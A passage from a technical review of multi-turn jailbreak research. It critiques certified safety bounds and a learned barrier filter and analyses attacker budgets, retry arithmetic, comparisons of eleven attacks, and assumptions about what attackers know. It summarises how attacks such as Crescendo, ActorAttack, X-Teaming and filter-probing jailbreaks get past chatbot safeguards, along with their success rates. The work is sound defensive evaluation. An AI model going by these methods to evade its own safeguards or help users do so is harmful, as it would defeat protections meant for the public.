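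That contrast can't arise under their own definitions. Persistence requires the next state to be safe and to meet a further condition, so it can't be more probable than safety alone, and $\beta$ can't exceed $p$. A system with $\beta = 0.98$ must have a $p$ of at least 0.98, and for $p = 0.98$ the naive bound also allows 5 turns. The shrinkage limit $\alpha$ appears in neither formula. Persistence may still be a useful way to describe a conversation, but it doesn't increase the number of turns allowed.

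Liu and colleagues also prove that no better bound holds for every system. They construct a system with no memory, in which each turn draws a new state at random and that state is safe with probability $p$ regardless of what the user types. The turns are independent, so $\rho_k$ is exactly $p^k$. Since the attacker has no influence, the guarantee decays only because each of the $k$ turns could produce an unsafe state.

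Any better bound must therefore use some fact about how safety at one turn affects safety at the next. Liu and colleagues conclude that modes or persistence are necessary, but the proof shows only that some dependence between turns is necessary. For example, if a model that declined a request once always declined it for the rest of the conversation, one safe turn would guarantee safety against all later attempts at that request.

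### Measured safety and the certified bound

The experiments cover six models and 150 harmful prompts, with 100 trials per setting and an edit distance of 5. Liu and colleagues compare the certified bound with measured safety, the share of trials in which every turn stayed safe. One attack makes random edits at each turn, and the other escalates gradually in the style of Crescendo and adds random edits.

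| Model | Turns | Certified bound | Measured, random edits | Measured, gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 55% | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 32% | 73% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 51% | 85% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 28% | 70% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 36% | 66% | 55% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10 | 13% | 49% | 38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 | 2% | 30% | 22% |
| Vicuna 7B | 5 | 28% | 58% | 46% |

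Measured safety was above the bound in every setting, by 18 to 30 percentage points under escalation. This is weak evidence that the bound holds in practice, though Liu and colleagues take it as confirmation. The bound is supposed to hold against the worst permitted attacker, and random edits are much weaker than that. The escalation attack follows templates written in advance, so it is static, unlike the original Crescendo. For conversations longer than five turns, the researchers pad the start with harmless messages. A bound of 2% would also be hard for any attack to violate.

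Liu and colleagues suggest that their structural properties may generalize beyond character edits, because escalation didn't break the bound. But they also cite success rates of 96–98% for X-Teaming, which leave only 2–4% of requests safe, far below any of the five-turn bounds in the table. This doesn't contradict the certificate, since X-Teaming isn't restricted to small edits and makes several attempts, but it gives little reason to trust the certificate outside its stated scope.

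The guarantees are also too weak to use. The best one, for GPT-4o, allows failures in up to 45% of five-turn conversations. For Llama 2, the measured $\beta$ is 0.79, so with a 10% target the horizon formula gives 0.1/0.21, which rounds down to zero turns. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones might do better.

The arithmetic also has a problem. Liu and colleagues calculate the certified bounds in the table with a single formula that combines modes and persistence. According to their proof, the combined bound equals the modes-only bound multiplied by $\beta$ once for every switch, so it can never be higher. Yet for Llama 2 at five turns they report 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for modes alone, and the combined bound is also higher at every other horizon.

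### Sampling a worst case

The definition of persistence requires $\beta$ to hold against every permitted attacker, but Liu and colleagues estimate it from 100 random samples per mode. A 60-character message has about $4 \times 10^{16}$ variants that differ in exactly five characters, counting only substitutions. The researchers use the lower end of a confidence interval, which protects against an unlucky sample but not against an attacker who picks the worst variant.

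Small samples miss many harmful outputs even when the message never changes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested 313 harmful queries without any jailbreak. The share for which Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful output rose from 1.6% to 74.0% when the researchers drew 10,000 replies to each query. Many of the queries that produced harmful output would have looked safe with only 100 replies each.

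Liu and colleagues' method of estimating $\beta$ also limits how high the estimate can be. They first set the permitted shrinkage of the margin at the 5th percentile of the safe samples, so about 5% of safe samples fail the persistence test by construction. A model that never gave an unsafe reply would score about 95 out of 100. The lower end of its confidence interval would be just under 0.9, so it couldn't be certified for even one turn with a 10% failure target.

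Liu and colleagues state that the formal guarantee covers character edits, not changes of meaning. Five edits are too few even to delete the word "detailed" and the space after it, which takes nine, although they list this deletion among their examples of permitted changes. Allowing slightly more edits weakens the guarantee considerably. For Llama 2 at five turns, the certified bound falls from 49% with three edits to 36% with five and 24% with seven. They note that the framework would extend to a distance between meanings if someone could certify a single turn under such a distance, but they have no method for doing so.

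### A barrier learned from recorded attacks

For *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2026) collected about 5,300 conversations in which four automated multi-turn attacks targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo. About 2,250 of the conversations ended in a successful jailbreak. GPT-4o scored every reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe.

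From these records they trained several small neural networks. A pretrained model first turns each message and reply into an embedding. One network updates a running state $x_k$ of the conversation from the previous state and the new message, and another predicts the embedding of the reply. These two networks make up the learned dynamics. A third, the safety predictor, estimates the reply's score before the chatbot writes the reply. Its output $h(x_{k-1}, u_k)$, where $u_k$ is the user's message, is the probability of an unsafe score minus the probability of the most likely safe score. Negative values mean safe, which is the opposite of the sign convention for the safety margin.

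The neural barrier function is the predictor's output for the worst message the user might send next:

$\phi_k(x) = \max_{u}\, h(x,u) + \eta$

The threshold $\eta \ge 0$ adds a safety margin. If $\phi_k$ is negative, then according to the predictor, no message in the set would jailbreak the model at this turn. In use, the filter scores the message the user sent, rather than searching for the worst one, and blocks it if $h + \eta \ge 0$.

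Training also penalizes states from which the next recorded message would get an unsafe prediction, so the networks learn to account for the next turn. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and a threshold of zero, ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful topic through related people and objects, succeeded on 38.5% of requests without this look-ahead penalty and 13.5% with it.

Hu and colleagues set the threshold to 0.001 for their main results. On 200 harmful requests to GPT-5, the filter cut ActorAttack's success rate from 35.5% to 4.0% and Crescendo's from 35.0% to 15.0%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cut ActorAttack's rate from 54.0% to 11.0% but Crescendo's only from 37.0% to 30.0%. Refusals of harmless questions in XSTest, a test of over-refusal, rose from 5.2% to 12.2% for GPT-5 and from 3.5% to 7.4% for Claude.

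The filter does more harm on exam questions. At the stricter threshold, GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 87.0% to 62.7% because blocked questions counted as wrong, while Crescendo's success rate fell from 56.5% to 26.0%. With the threshold at zero, the MMLU score was 85.1% and Crescendo succeeded on 48.5% of requests. Hu and colleagues recommend 0.0005 as a compromise. Many of the predictor's outputs lie very close to zero, so changing the threshold by one thousandth has large effects, and designers have very little room for a safety margin. In one of the paper's sample conversations, two harmless turns score about −0.001 and the message that succeeds scores 0.0002.

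### What "invariant safety" depends on

Hu and colleagues aim for what they call invariant safety, which means that once the chatbot's reply is inside a certain safe set, every later reply stays inside it, whatever the user asks. They prove that this holds if the barrier is negative in the current state and would remain negative after any message in the permitted set. The proof assumes that the learned dynamics describe the conversation correctly and that the safety predictor classifies replies correctly. Training makes both assumptions approximately true for the recorded conversations but doesn't establish either for new ones.

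The permitted set is even harder to justify. It is defined as "all reasonable queries" in the given context, and training the barrier requires the worst of them. Since nobody can search that set, Hu and colleagues assume that each recorded attack message was the worst possible one at its turn. Those messages were only the ones that four automated attacks generated against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The guarantee is therefore relative to the learned dynamics and the training attacks. If its premises held for the test conversations, no attack would have succeeded. Crescendo succeeded against the filtered GPT-4o 26.0% of the time, so at least one premise was false for those conversations.

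Hu and colleagues did test an attacker who takes the barrier into account by generating three candidate messages each turn and sending the one with the highest barrier value. Crescendo's success rate against filtered GPT-3.5 Turbo barely changed, from 43.0% to 43.5%. But the filter blocks messages with high values, so someone trying to evade it would look for a harmful message with a low value. The result is therefore weak evidence about evasion. An attacker can also learn from which messages the filter blocks. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) criticize detection defenses, including this one, for leaving the attacker free to score each reply and refine the next message.

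### The barrier in a later comparison

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *TRACE* while evaluating their own defense, which weighs a benign and a hostile reading of the user's intent. They put Hu and colleagues' released filter in front of Llama 3.1 8B and ran seven multi-turn attacks on 120 harmful requests.

| Attack | In the barrier's training data? | Success rate, no defense | Success rate, with barrier |
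|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | Yes | 45.0% | 7.5% |
| Crescendo | Yes | 74.2% | 60.0% |
| ICON (forged documents) | No | 86.7% | 7.5% |
| AMA (analogies) | No | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| FITD (small commitments that grow) | No | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Chain-of-Attacks | No | 98.3% | 87.4% |
| X-Teaming | No | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| Average | | 74.9% | 50.6% |

Miah and colleagues see a generalization gap, in which the barrier transfers to some styles of attack and not to others. But the gap doesn't match which attacks were in the training data. The barrier almost stopped ICON, which was not in that data, and did little against Crescendo, which was.

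The barrier also raises the effort an attacker needs unevenly, which the average hides. Miah and colleagues divide the attacker's average effort per request by the success rate, and compare the result with that for the undefended model. With the barrier, each successful jailbreak took 31 times as much effort for ICON, but only 1.2 times as much for X-Teaming and 1.1 times as much for Chain-of-Attacks. A user free to choose among the seven attacks would use one of the last two.

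Miah and colleagues ran the filter with a threshold of zero, so the comparison doesn't show how well a stricter threshold would work. The result for Crescendo is about what one would expect from Hu and colleagues' own figures at zero. Raising the threshold would probably block more attacks, with the loss already seen on MMLU. At zero, the filter interfered fairly little with legitimate use. Full compliance with the harmless prompts in XSTest was 92.4% with the filter and 92.8% without it, though on a second set of harmless prompts the filter lowered it from 93.2% to 82.5%.

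### Small or realistic move sets

Earlier research on attacks against image classifiers usually limited the attacker to tiny changes to a given picture. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on attacks against language models, observes that researchers now almost always leave the attacker's search unbounded, because any input might produce a harmful reply. Without an agreed set of permitted inputs, attacks and defenses are hard to compare. Limiting the user to small changes to a fixed message solves that problem, but people who get a refusal usually ask for something else or rephrase the request rather than misspell it.

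An analyst can also specify a probability distribution over messages and certify the risk under it. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a verifier that computes a firm bound for each prompt, then samples prompts from a distribution of attacks and contexts to estimate the share that is risky. *Lumos* (2025) extends statistical certification to whole dialogues, with specifications for messages that follow a random walk and for messages that adapt. The distribution can include paraphrases and gradual escalation, which an edit-distance limit of five would not cover. But the guarantee applies only to random draws from that distribution, so it doesn't cover an attacker who chooses messages deliberately.

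The analyst therefore has to choose between a move set small enough to certify and one wide enough to include what the human red teamers did in the 2024 study. The small set leaves out nearly everything they did. With the wide set, the analyst can only measure success rates, which depend on how hard the attackers tried.

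## Setting the user's budget

An analyst who measures success rates over a wide move set has to state how much effort the attackers made. Computer security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor. An attacker could in principle break a cipher with a 128-bit key by trying all $2^{128}$ keys, but that would take more computation than anyone can carry out, so cryptographers treat the cipher as secure.

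*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) argues for judging chatbots in the same way. It compares two hypothetical models, one that complies with a harmful request immediately and one that refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second takes ten times as much effort to break. A cipher's designer can count the keys, but chatbot testers know only how much effort the attacks they tried took, and somebody may later find one that takes less.

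### What an attacker pays with

An attacker can run out of several different things, and each defense makes only some of them scarce.

| Unit | What it counts | Defenses that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | User messages in one conversation | Limits on conversation length; filters that read the whole conversation and can end it |
| Conversations | Fresh starts | Monitoring that links one account's conversations |
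| Target calls | Responses from the target model, across all conversations | Rate limits and daily caps; safety training, which lowers the chance of success per call |
| Accounts | Identities the provider can see | Bans and identity checks |
| Attacker calls | Responses from the attacker's own model, which writes or revises messages | None directly |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations, on anyone's hardware | Keeping the weights secret, which rules out attacks that need them |
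| Working hours | People's time spent designing, typing and checking | Frequent changes to the safeguards, which make old work useless |
| Money | All of the above at market prices | Anything that makes the other units scarcer |

Limiting a resource, such as turns or restarts, helps only if the attacker would otherwise have used more of it. A limit on turns does little against someone who splits a task across conversations, but it does hinder gradual escalation. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports that success rises with the number of turns. A ban on restarts hurts some attacks far more than others. Under the smaller of Zhang and colleagues' two budgets, which allowed no restarts, the success rate against Llama 3 8B fell from 76.6% to 45.3% for X-Teaming, which normally restarts with a new strategy when one fails. The rate fell only from 93.1% to 88.7% for FITD,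 which relies on small commitments that grow.

Using money as a common unit requires many assumptions. The dollar estimates in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) depend on the price per attempt, how common and how distinct the working jailbreaks are, and how cleverly the attacker searches for them.

### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

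$1-(1-p)^K$

With $p = 0.02$, a single attempt almost always fails. A user who makes 35 attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, and a user who makes 100 has an 87% chance. If the provider bans the account after 10 attempts, the chance falls to 18%.

The ban is only as effective as the provider's control over how many accounts one person can open. Someone with ten accounts gets all 100 attempts back, and the chance of success returns to 87%. An attacker who keeps opening accounts needs about 5.5 of them per success on average. If each takes a minute to create, that is only about five and a half minutes of work.

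The same arithmetic works for conversations. Suppose a five-turn attack succeeds in 10% of conversations. A budget of 100 target calls allows 20 conversations and an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, while 10 calls allow two conversations and a 19% chance. Per call, this attack is about as effective as the single-message attack with a 2% chance of success. But a four-turn limit would stop the five-turn attack and would not affect the single-message one.

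In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much retrying alone can achieve. They gave Llama 2 7B 50 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When they took one response per request, none of their three judging methods counted any successes. They then sampled 100 responses to each request at an ordinary randomness setting. A language model judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. Llama 2 is a small model from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, but they show that a single refusal can be misleading.

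The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If the provider makes replies deterministic, repeating an identical message achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from refusals can do better than the formula predicts.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

An average success rate can hide large differences between requests. Suppose half the requests have a 4% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is 2%, the same as if every request had a 2% chance. After 10 attempts per request, the attacker has succeeded on 17% of requests, which a tester could hardly distinguish from the 18% expected with equal chances. After 100 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on 49%, compared with 87% with equal chances, and more attempts can't raise the 49% above 50%.

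Real requests differ in this way. As a baseline for 19 attacks, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to several models at four different budgets. The table compares the results for two of the models with what the retry formula predicts if every request is equally difficult, using the result at 5 calls to set $p$.

| Target calls per request | GPT-3.5, measured | GPT-3.5, predicted | Claude Sonnet 4, measured | Claude Sonnet 4, predicted |
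|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 46% | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 56% | 84% | 5% | 14% |
| 36 | 63% | 99% | 6% | 31% |
| 80 | 67% | Over 99.9% | 9% | 56% |

The predictions are far too high because the easy requests succeed early and only the difficult ones remain. An analyst who tested only a few attempts and then applied the retry formula would greatly overstate the risk at 80 calls.

The opposite error, underestimating success, is also common. It can happen when a tester estimates each request's chance of success separately from 100 attempts and puts those estimates into the formula. A request with no successes then gets a chance of zero, although its true chance might be 1 in 500. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that this method underestimated the success rate at 1,000 attempts by 12 percentage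 points on average. In one test on GPT-4.1 mini, it predicted 77% when the true rate was 93%.

Feng and colleagues instead assume that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts $N$, the share of requests on which the attacker still has no success is then approximately

$C \cdot N^{-\alpha}$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the data. The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how many very difficult requests there are. If $\alpha = 0.4$ and 40% of requests have survived 100 attempts, about 16% will survive 1,000. With equal chances, 0.01% would. This method's average error at 1,000 attempts was 1.7 points, again using 100 attempts per request.

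*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) had already reported a similar power law, in which success approaches 100% at a rate set by a fixed power of $N$. This is surprising because the chance that any one request still hasn't succeeded after $N$ attempts should fall exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the pattern as a result of averaging over requests. Each request's chance of failure falls exponentially, but the average falls much more slowly if enough requests have a very small chance of success on each attempt.

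In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. He ran up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests against two small open-weight models and found that the exponent kept increasing with the budget. His alternative uses a different distribution of difficulty and predicted results at large budgets more accurately than the beta model did. This accuracy matters most for well-funded attackers, whose budgets most exceed what testers can measure. Both approaches treat the attempts on a request as independent, so neither describes an attacker who revises each message after seeing the last reply.

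### Many conversations under one certificate

A guarantee for a single conversation also weakens when the user can start new ones. Suppose an analyst certifies that a conversation stays safe with probability at least 0.9 against every permitted attacker. If the true probability is exactly 0.9, ten independent conversations all stay safe with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. This calculation applies the naive bound for turns to whole conversations.

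The certified 35% is a lower limit, so the true probability may be higher. As with turns, this limit holds even if the attacker learns along the way, as long as every message stays within the permitted set and each conversation starts afresh.

To be 90% sure that ten conversations all stay safe, the developer needs a certificate of about 99% for each. The persistent person with a weekend has about 1,000 target calls, enough for 200 five-turn conversations. To be 90% sure that all 200 stay safe, the developer would need each conversation to fail at most once in about 1,900 tries. Certificates for language models are far weaker than that, so the developer would have to limit the number of conversations or accept a weaker guarantee.

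### Eleven attacks with equal target calls

Comparisons between attacks are misleading when one attack gets extra attempts that aren't counted. Luo and Han point out that some researchers count a success if any of an attack's variants works, so an attack with eight templates gets eight tries in what looks like one run. Luo and Han instead fix the total number of queries, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repetitions of each.

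*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) uses this principle to compare 11 black-box attacks. Three use templates that people wrote in advance. One, Best-of-N, randomly changes the letters of a message and tries again. In the other seven, a language model writes or revises the messages. The main tests used 200 harmful requests and five target models, with up to 100 target calls per request. Every response counted toward the attacker's budget, including refusals, blocked replies and warm-up responses, and the attack stopped at the first success. Template attacks did not repeat identical messages to a deterministic model just to use up their budget.

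Which attack succeeded more often depended on the call budget. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which explores a branching tree of possible messages, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. That final gap is only nine requests out of 200, but He and colleagues found the same reversal in a second set of requests when they averaged over the five models. Against GPT-4o, however, TAP was still well ahead at 100 calls, with 85.0% to 54.5%.

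Simple methods stayed competitive. Best-of-N averaged 81.3% across the five models, more than six of the seven attacks that use a language model. The exception was ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and embeds it in another task, and averaged 98.7%. CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task, averaged 90.7% with eight templates. Its budget is low partly because it counts only calls to the target model. He and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the working hours CodeAttack's designers had already spent on the templates.

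The result may not carry over to stronger targets. In a smaller test on GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 20 calls and a different judge, Best-of-N averaged 7% and CodeAttack about 18%, while TAP averaged 35%. Because the budget, judge and targets all changed, we can't tell which caused the difference, but the comparison suggests that random retrying is much less effective against better-defended models.

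He and colleagues also counted calls to the attacker's own model. The next table shows how many target calls each of four attacks needed to reach a given success rate against Llama 3.1 8B on the second set of requests, and the average number of attacker calls per request at that point.

| Attack | 60% success: target calls | 60% success: attacker calls | 90% success: target calls | 90% success: attacker calls |
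|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | Not reached in 100 | – |

ReNeLLM uses by far the fewest target calls, but it needs more than twice as many attacker calls as PAIR to reach 60%. A provider that caps target calls would therefore push a sensible attacker toward ReNeLLM, which relies mostly on attacker calls that the provider can't see.

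Each target call in these tests contained only the current message. The results therefore concern retrying, and an analyst can't apply the rankings directly to multi-turn attacks, in which most calls set up a later one.

### Risk as a function of computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A language model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens. The total includes the operations of the target model, the attacker's model, the judge and any search that uses the target's weights. The resulting risk-compute curve plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation used per request.

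They summarize the curve by the amount of computation at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests. If the attack doesn't reach half within the ten-step limit, they record this amount as infinite, though it may just be larger than any they tested.

The most striking comparison is across the training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers trained the base model first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The amounts of compute below are in trillions of operations.

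| Training stage | Templates | PAIR | GCG (uses the weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Preference training | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

The models from every later training stage were much harder to break than the base model, but the last two were easier to break than the supervised fine-tuned model. With templates, the budget needed to reach 50% fell by half between the supervised fine-tuned model and the final one. A developer who tested only the final model would not learn that an earlier version was harder to break.

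The computation needed also varied with the type of harm. For a version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, reaching 50% with templates took about five times as much computation for harassment, the highest category, as for cybercrime, the lowest. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that safety training data cover some harms much better than others. Because cybercrime took the least computation, the average across categories overstates the work factor for an attacker interested in it.

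The absolute figures need careful interpretation. The judge has 8 billion parameters and processes about 2,000 tokens per call, which takes around 32 trillion operations by the paper's own formula. Several totals in the table are smaller than that, so they must use a lower figure for the judge. A real attacker could read the reply instead of using a judge.

### Target calls or computation

The two papers disagree about which unit should come first. Ehghaghi and colleagues object to counting queries because one attack step can require far more work than another. In each step of GCG, the attacker uses the target's weights to test 128 candidate changes to a message, whereas a template attack sends one message. Measuring computation puts both attacks on the same scale. The measure doesn't depend on the hardware, and an analyst can multiply it by a suitable factor to get energy, processor time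 or money.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which reimplements published attacks, compares their success with the average number of tokens they use per query. ReNeLLM appears to need few resources by that measure but many by He and colleagues' count of attacker calls.

He et al. give three reasons for preferring to measure the budget in calls to the target model. First, every black-box attack must query the target, while only some use an attacker model or gradients. Second, providers limit access through quotas and suspensions, so an attacker may run out of target calls long before running out of computation. Third, anyone running a test can count calls, but they can only guess how much computation a closed model used to produce a reply. They also object to combining all resources into one number, because an attacker can't use spare processors to get permission to send more messages.

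Their case is stronger for a hosted chatbot. The provider runs the target model, so counting its operations as the attacker's effort can make a model look robust merely because it is large. For Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% with GCG rose 20-fold between the smallest and largest versions tested, but the largest is about 15 times the size and takes about 15 times as much compute to run. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a larger model. With templates, the compute needed rose only 2.8-fold.

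Once an attacker has downloaded the weights, nobody can cap their calls or ban their account any longer, so they are limited mainly by computation and working hours.

Some attackers use both kinds of access, searching for a jailbreak on an open model and then sending the result to a closed one. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this by developing attacks on a 500-million-parameter model and using them on an 8-billion-parameter model, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. Counting only calls to the target leaves out nearly all of that search. For a hosted chatbot, the analyst should therefore set the main budget in target calls and state separately what computation the attacker can do elsewhere.

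### Reporting success against a budget

Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, which would have shown that the curves for TAP and Best-of-N cross. Some researchers prefer a single score. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), for example, gives each success less credit the more queries it took. Such a score makes attacks easy to rank, but it fixes how much an extra query matters, which is very different for someone with 10 calls and a team with 100,000. With the curve, readers can look up the success rate at the budget of the attacker they are worried about.

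The report also has to name the unit of effort. Miah and colleagues measure each attack's effort in its own unit, such as turns, attempts or iterations. That is enough to compare one attack with and without a defense, but not to compare the effort of attacks measured in different units.

The stopping rule can change the apparent work factor even when the model stays the same. In the earlier example, half the requests have a 4% chance of success per attempt and half have none. Suppose the tester stops each request at its first success. With a cap of 10 attempts per request, the tester needs about 55 attempts for each success. With a cap of 100, the tester needs about 127, because many more attempts go to requests that can never succeed. An attacker who will accept any harmful answer can move on early, but one who needs a particular answer may have to keep trying, possibly on a request that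 has no chance of success.

A judge's mistakes also add up as the budget grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will have recorded a false success for 63% of requests after 100 independent replies to each, even if the model never gave harmful help. Biroli ran two automated judges on the same outputs. One flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. When he checked a sample of one model's outputs by hand, 14% of those flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. For that model, the expected number of attempts needed to break the most difficult request was about 100 using the first judge's labels and, by extrapolation, about 20,000 using the second's.

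For the persistent user with a weekend to spare, the analyst could plot the share of requests on which the attack succeeds at every budget from 1 to 1,000 calls to the target model. The caption would give the maximum number of turns per conversation, whether the attacker may restart, and when the test stops. It would also name the judge and give the rate at which it flags harmless replies, measured on a human-checked sample.

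## Deciding what the user knows

A user with a budget of 1,000 calls to the target model can achieve much more by knowing which messages are worth sending. Threat models often describe that knowledge with a single phrase, such as "black-box access", that covers only part of it. A biologist who has never tried a jailbreak and an experienced jailbreaker who knows no biology can both have black-box access, but will get stuck at different points. The analyst needs separate assumptions about access to the model's internals, knowledge of the defense, skill at jailbreaking, and expertise in the harmful subject.

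### Four kinds of knowledge

An attacker with access to the weights can calculate how each change to a message affects the reply, run any number of tests, and retrain the model to stop refusing, all without the provider seeing. Providers do know what access they have given, because they decide whether to release the weights and whether the API returns internal scores along with the text.

An attacker who knows the defense can break its parts one at a time. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on layered safeguards, distinguishes attackers who can run each component separately, those who can see which component blocked a message, and those who learn only that it was blocked. Hiding which component blocked a message is difficult because a filter's refusal may be worded differently from the model's or arrive after a different delay. In 2025, responses from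 Claude Opus 4's API explicitly identified the component. A provider may notice someone working out a filter's threshold, since this tends to take many similar messages on either side of it, but someone who learned the design from a published paper doesn't leave that evidence.

Skill at jailbreaking raises the chance of success per call, and it can make up for very limited access. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, describe an automated attack that defeated Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters using only whether each message had been flagged. Developing the attack took months of expert work, and they note that Anthropic designed its filters to resist less skilled people. Many safeguards take much less skill to bypass. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave biology novices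 several models from 2025, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, though some had experience with prompting. A provider can infer that somebody skilled is involved when it sees a new technique, but not when it sees a familiar one, because anyone could be using it.

Subject expertise helps an attacker ask precise questions, notice wrong answers and fill the gaps in partial ones. It shows in the user's vocabulary and follow-up questions, but legitimate scientists write the same way.

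### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's later version: "The enemy knows the system being used." Only the key stays secret, which works because a key is short and random. Its owners can easily replace it if it leaks, and with a good cipher the encrypted messages reveal practically nothing about it.

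A chatbot's safeguards have no equivalent part. The provider can hide a filter's weights and thresholds from users, but replacing the weights means training and testing a new filter. Changing a threshold is quick, but it also changes how many harmless messages the filter blocks, and an attack that scored far below the old threshold will probably pass the new one. Each response also reveals something about the filter. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, approximated the hidden safeguards of three commercial chatbots from their replies alone, with a rule-matching rate above 0.92.

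The principle's case against relying on a secret design therefore applies to chatbots too, but its remedy of keeping only the key secret doesn't carry over. A cryptographer can let the attacker know everything except the key and still have strong protection. An analyst of a chatbot first has to decide whether the weights and thresholds are part of the design, which the attacker knows, or part of the key, which stays secret.

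### Full knowledge or secrecy

The main reason to assume full knowledge is that secrets leak, often without the defender noticing. A guarantee that depends on a secret can therefore stop holding while the defender still relies on it.

Secrecy may also affect who finds the flaws. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose which system to search, some to report flaws and others to exploit them. Exploiters usually gain more from a flaw, and a closed system takes more effort to examine than an open one. Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to an exploiter and 3 to a reporter, and the effort of examining the closed system is 4 on the same scale. Then no reporter will examine it, though an exploiter might. Park and Park prove that with enough hackers, and under certain conditions on their rewards, an exploiter is more likely to be the first to find a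 flaw in any closed system than in any open one.

This result gives only limited support for publishing a filter's weights. The model leaves out what happens after a discovery and assumes that reported flaws get fixed, but fixing a filter may require retraining. The proof also assumes that at least some reporters can examine open systems for free. "Open" here means inexpensive to examine, so a provider can make a system more open by paying researchers for reports and promising not to sue them, while keeping the weights and thresholds private.

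Hall and colleagues agree that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to secrecy as the main protection. They also point out that publishing the metric an AI system optimizes can make the metric easier to game, and so make the system less useful. They know of no good parallel in security research. A practical objection to assuming that the user has full knowledge is that every available filter may fail under that assumption, in which case the analysis can't help a developer choose between them.

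The argument for secrecy is that it delays attackers. In *STACK*, an attacker who could see which component had blocked each message succeeded on 71% of a set of clearly harmful requests. When McKenzie and colleagues developed the attack on a substitute set of safeguards and transferred it to the target, it succeeded on 33%. They recommend making all refusals look alike.

We can't attribute the whole gap to secrecy. The researchers used far less computation for the transferred attack, which probably lowered its success rate. But they also picked the best transferred versions by testing them against the target's individual components, which the hypothetical attacker could not have done. The transferred attack needed only 40 messages per request, so monitoring would be less likely to catch it, and hiding the components may push attackers toward it.

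The time helps only if the provider monitors for attacks. Otherwise, the attacker just finishes later. Davies and colleagues' attack triggered many flags while it searched for a weakness. They ran it on accounts exempt from bans and expect that a standard account would have been banned. Secrecy forced the attacker to probe, and the provider could detect the probing.

A developer can test against users who know the design and users who don't, and report both results. The difference estimates how much protection secrecy currently provides. Only the result for users who know the design should support a long-term safety claim.

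### Assumptions in multi-turn papers

*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) states its assumptions in unusual detail. Its system, Mastermind, uses several AI agents to plan an attack, carry it out and learn from the result. The table compares the paper's threat model with the one for Kuo and colleagues' filter. The system prompt is the developer's instructions, which the model reads before the conversation.

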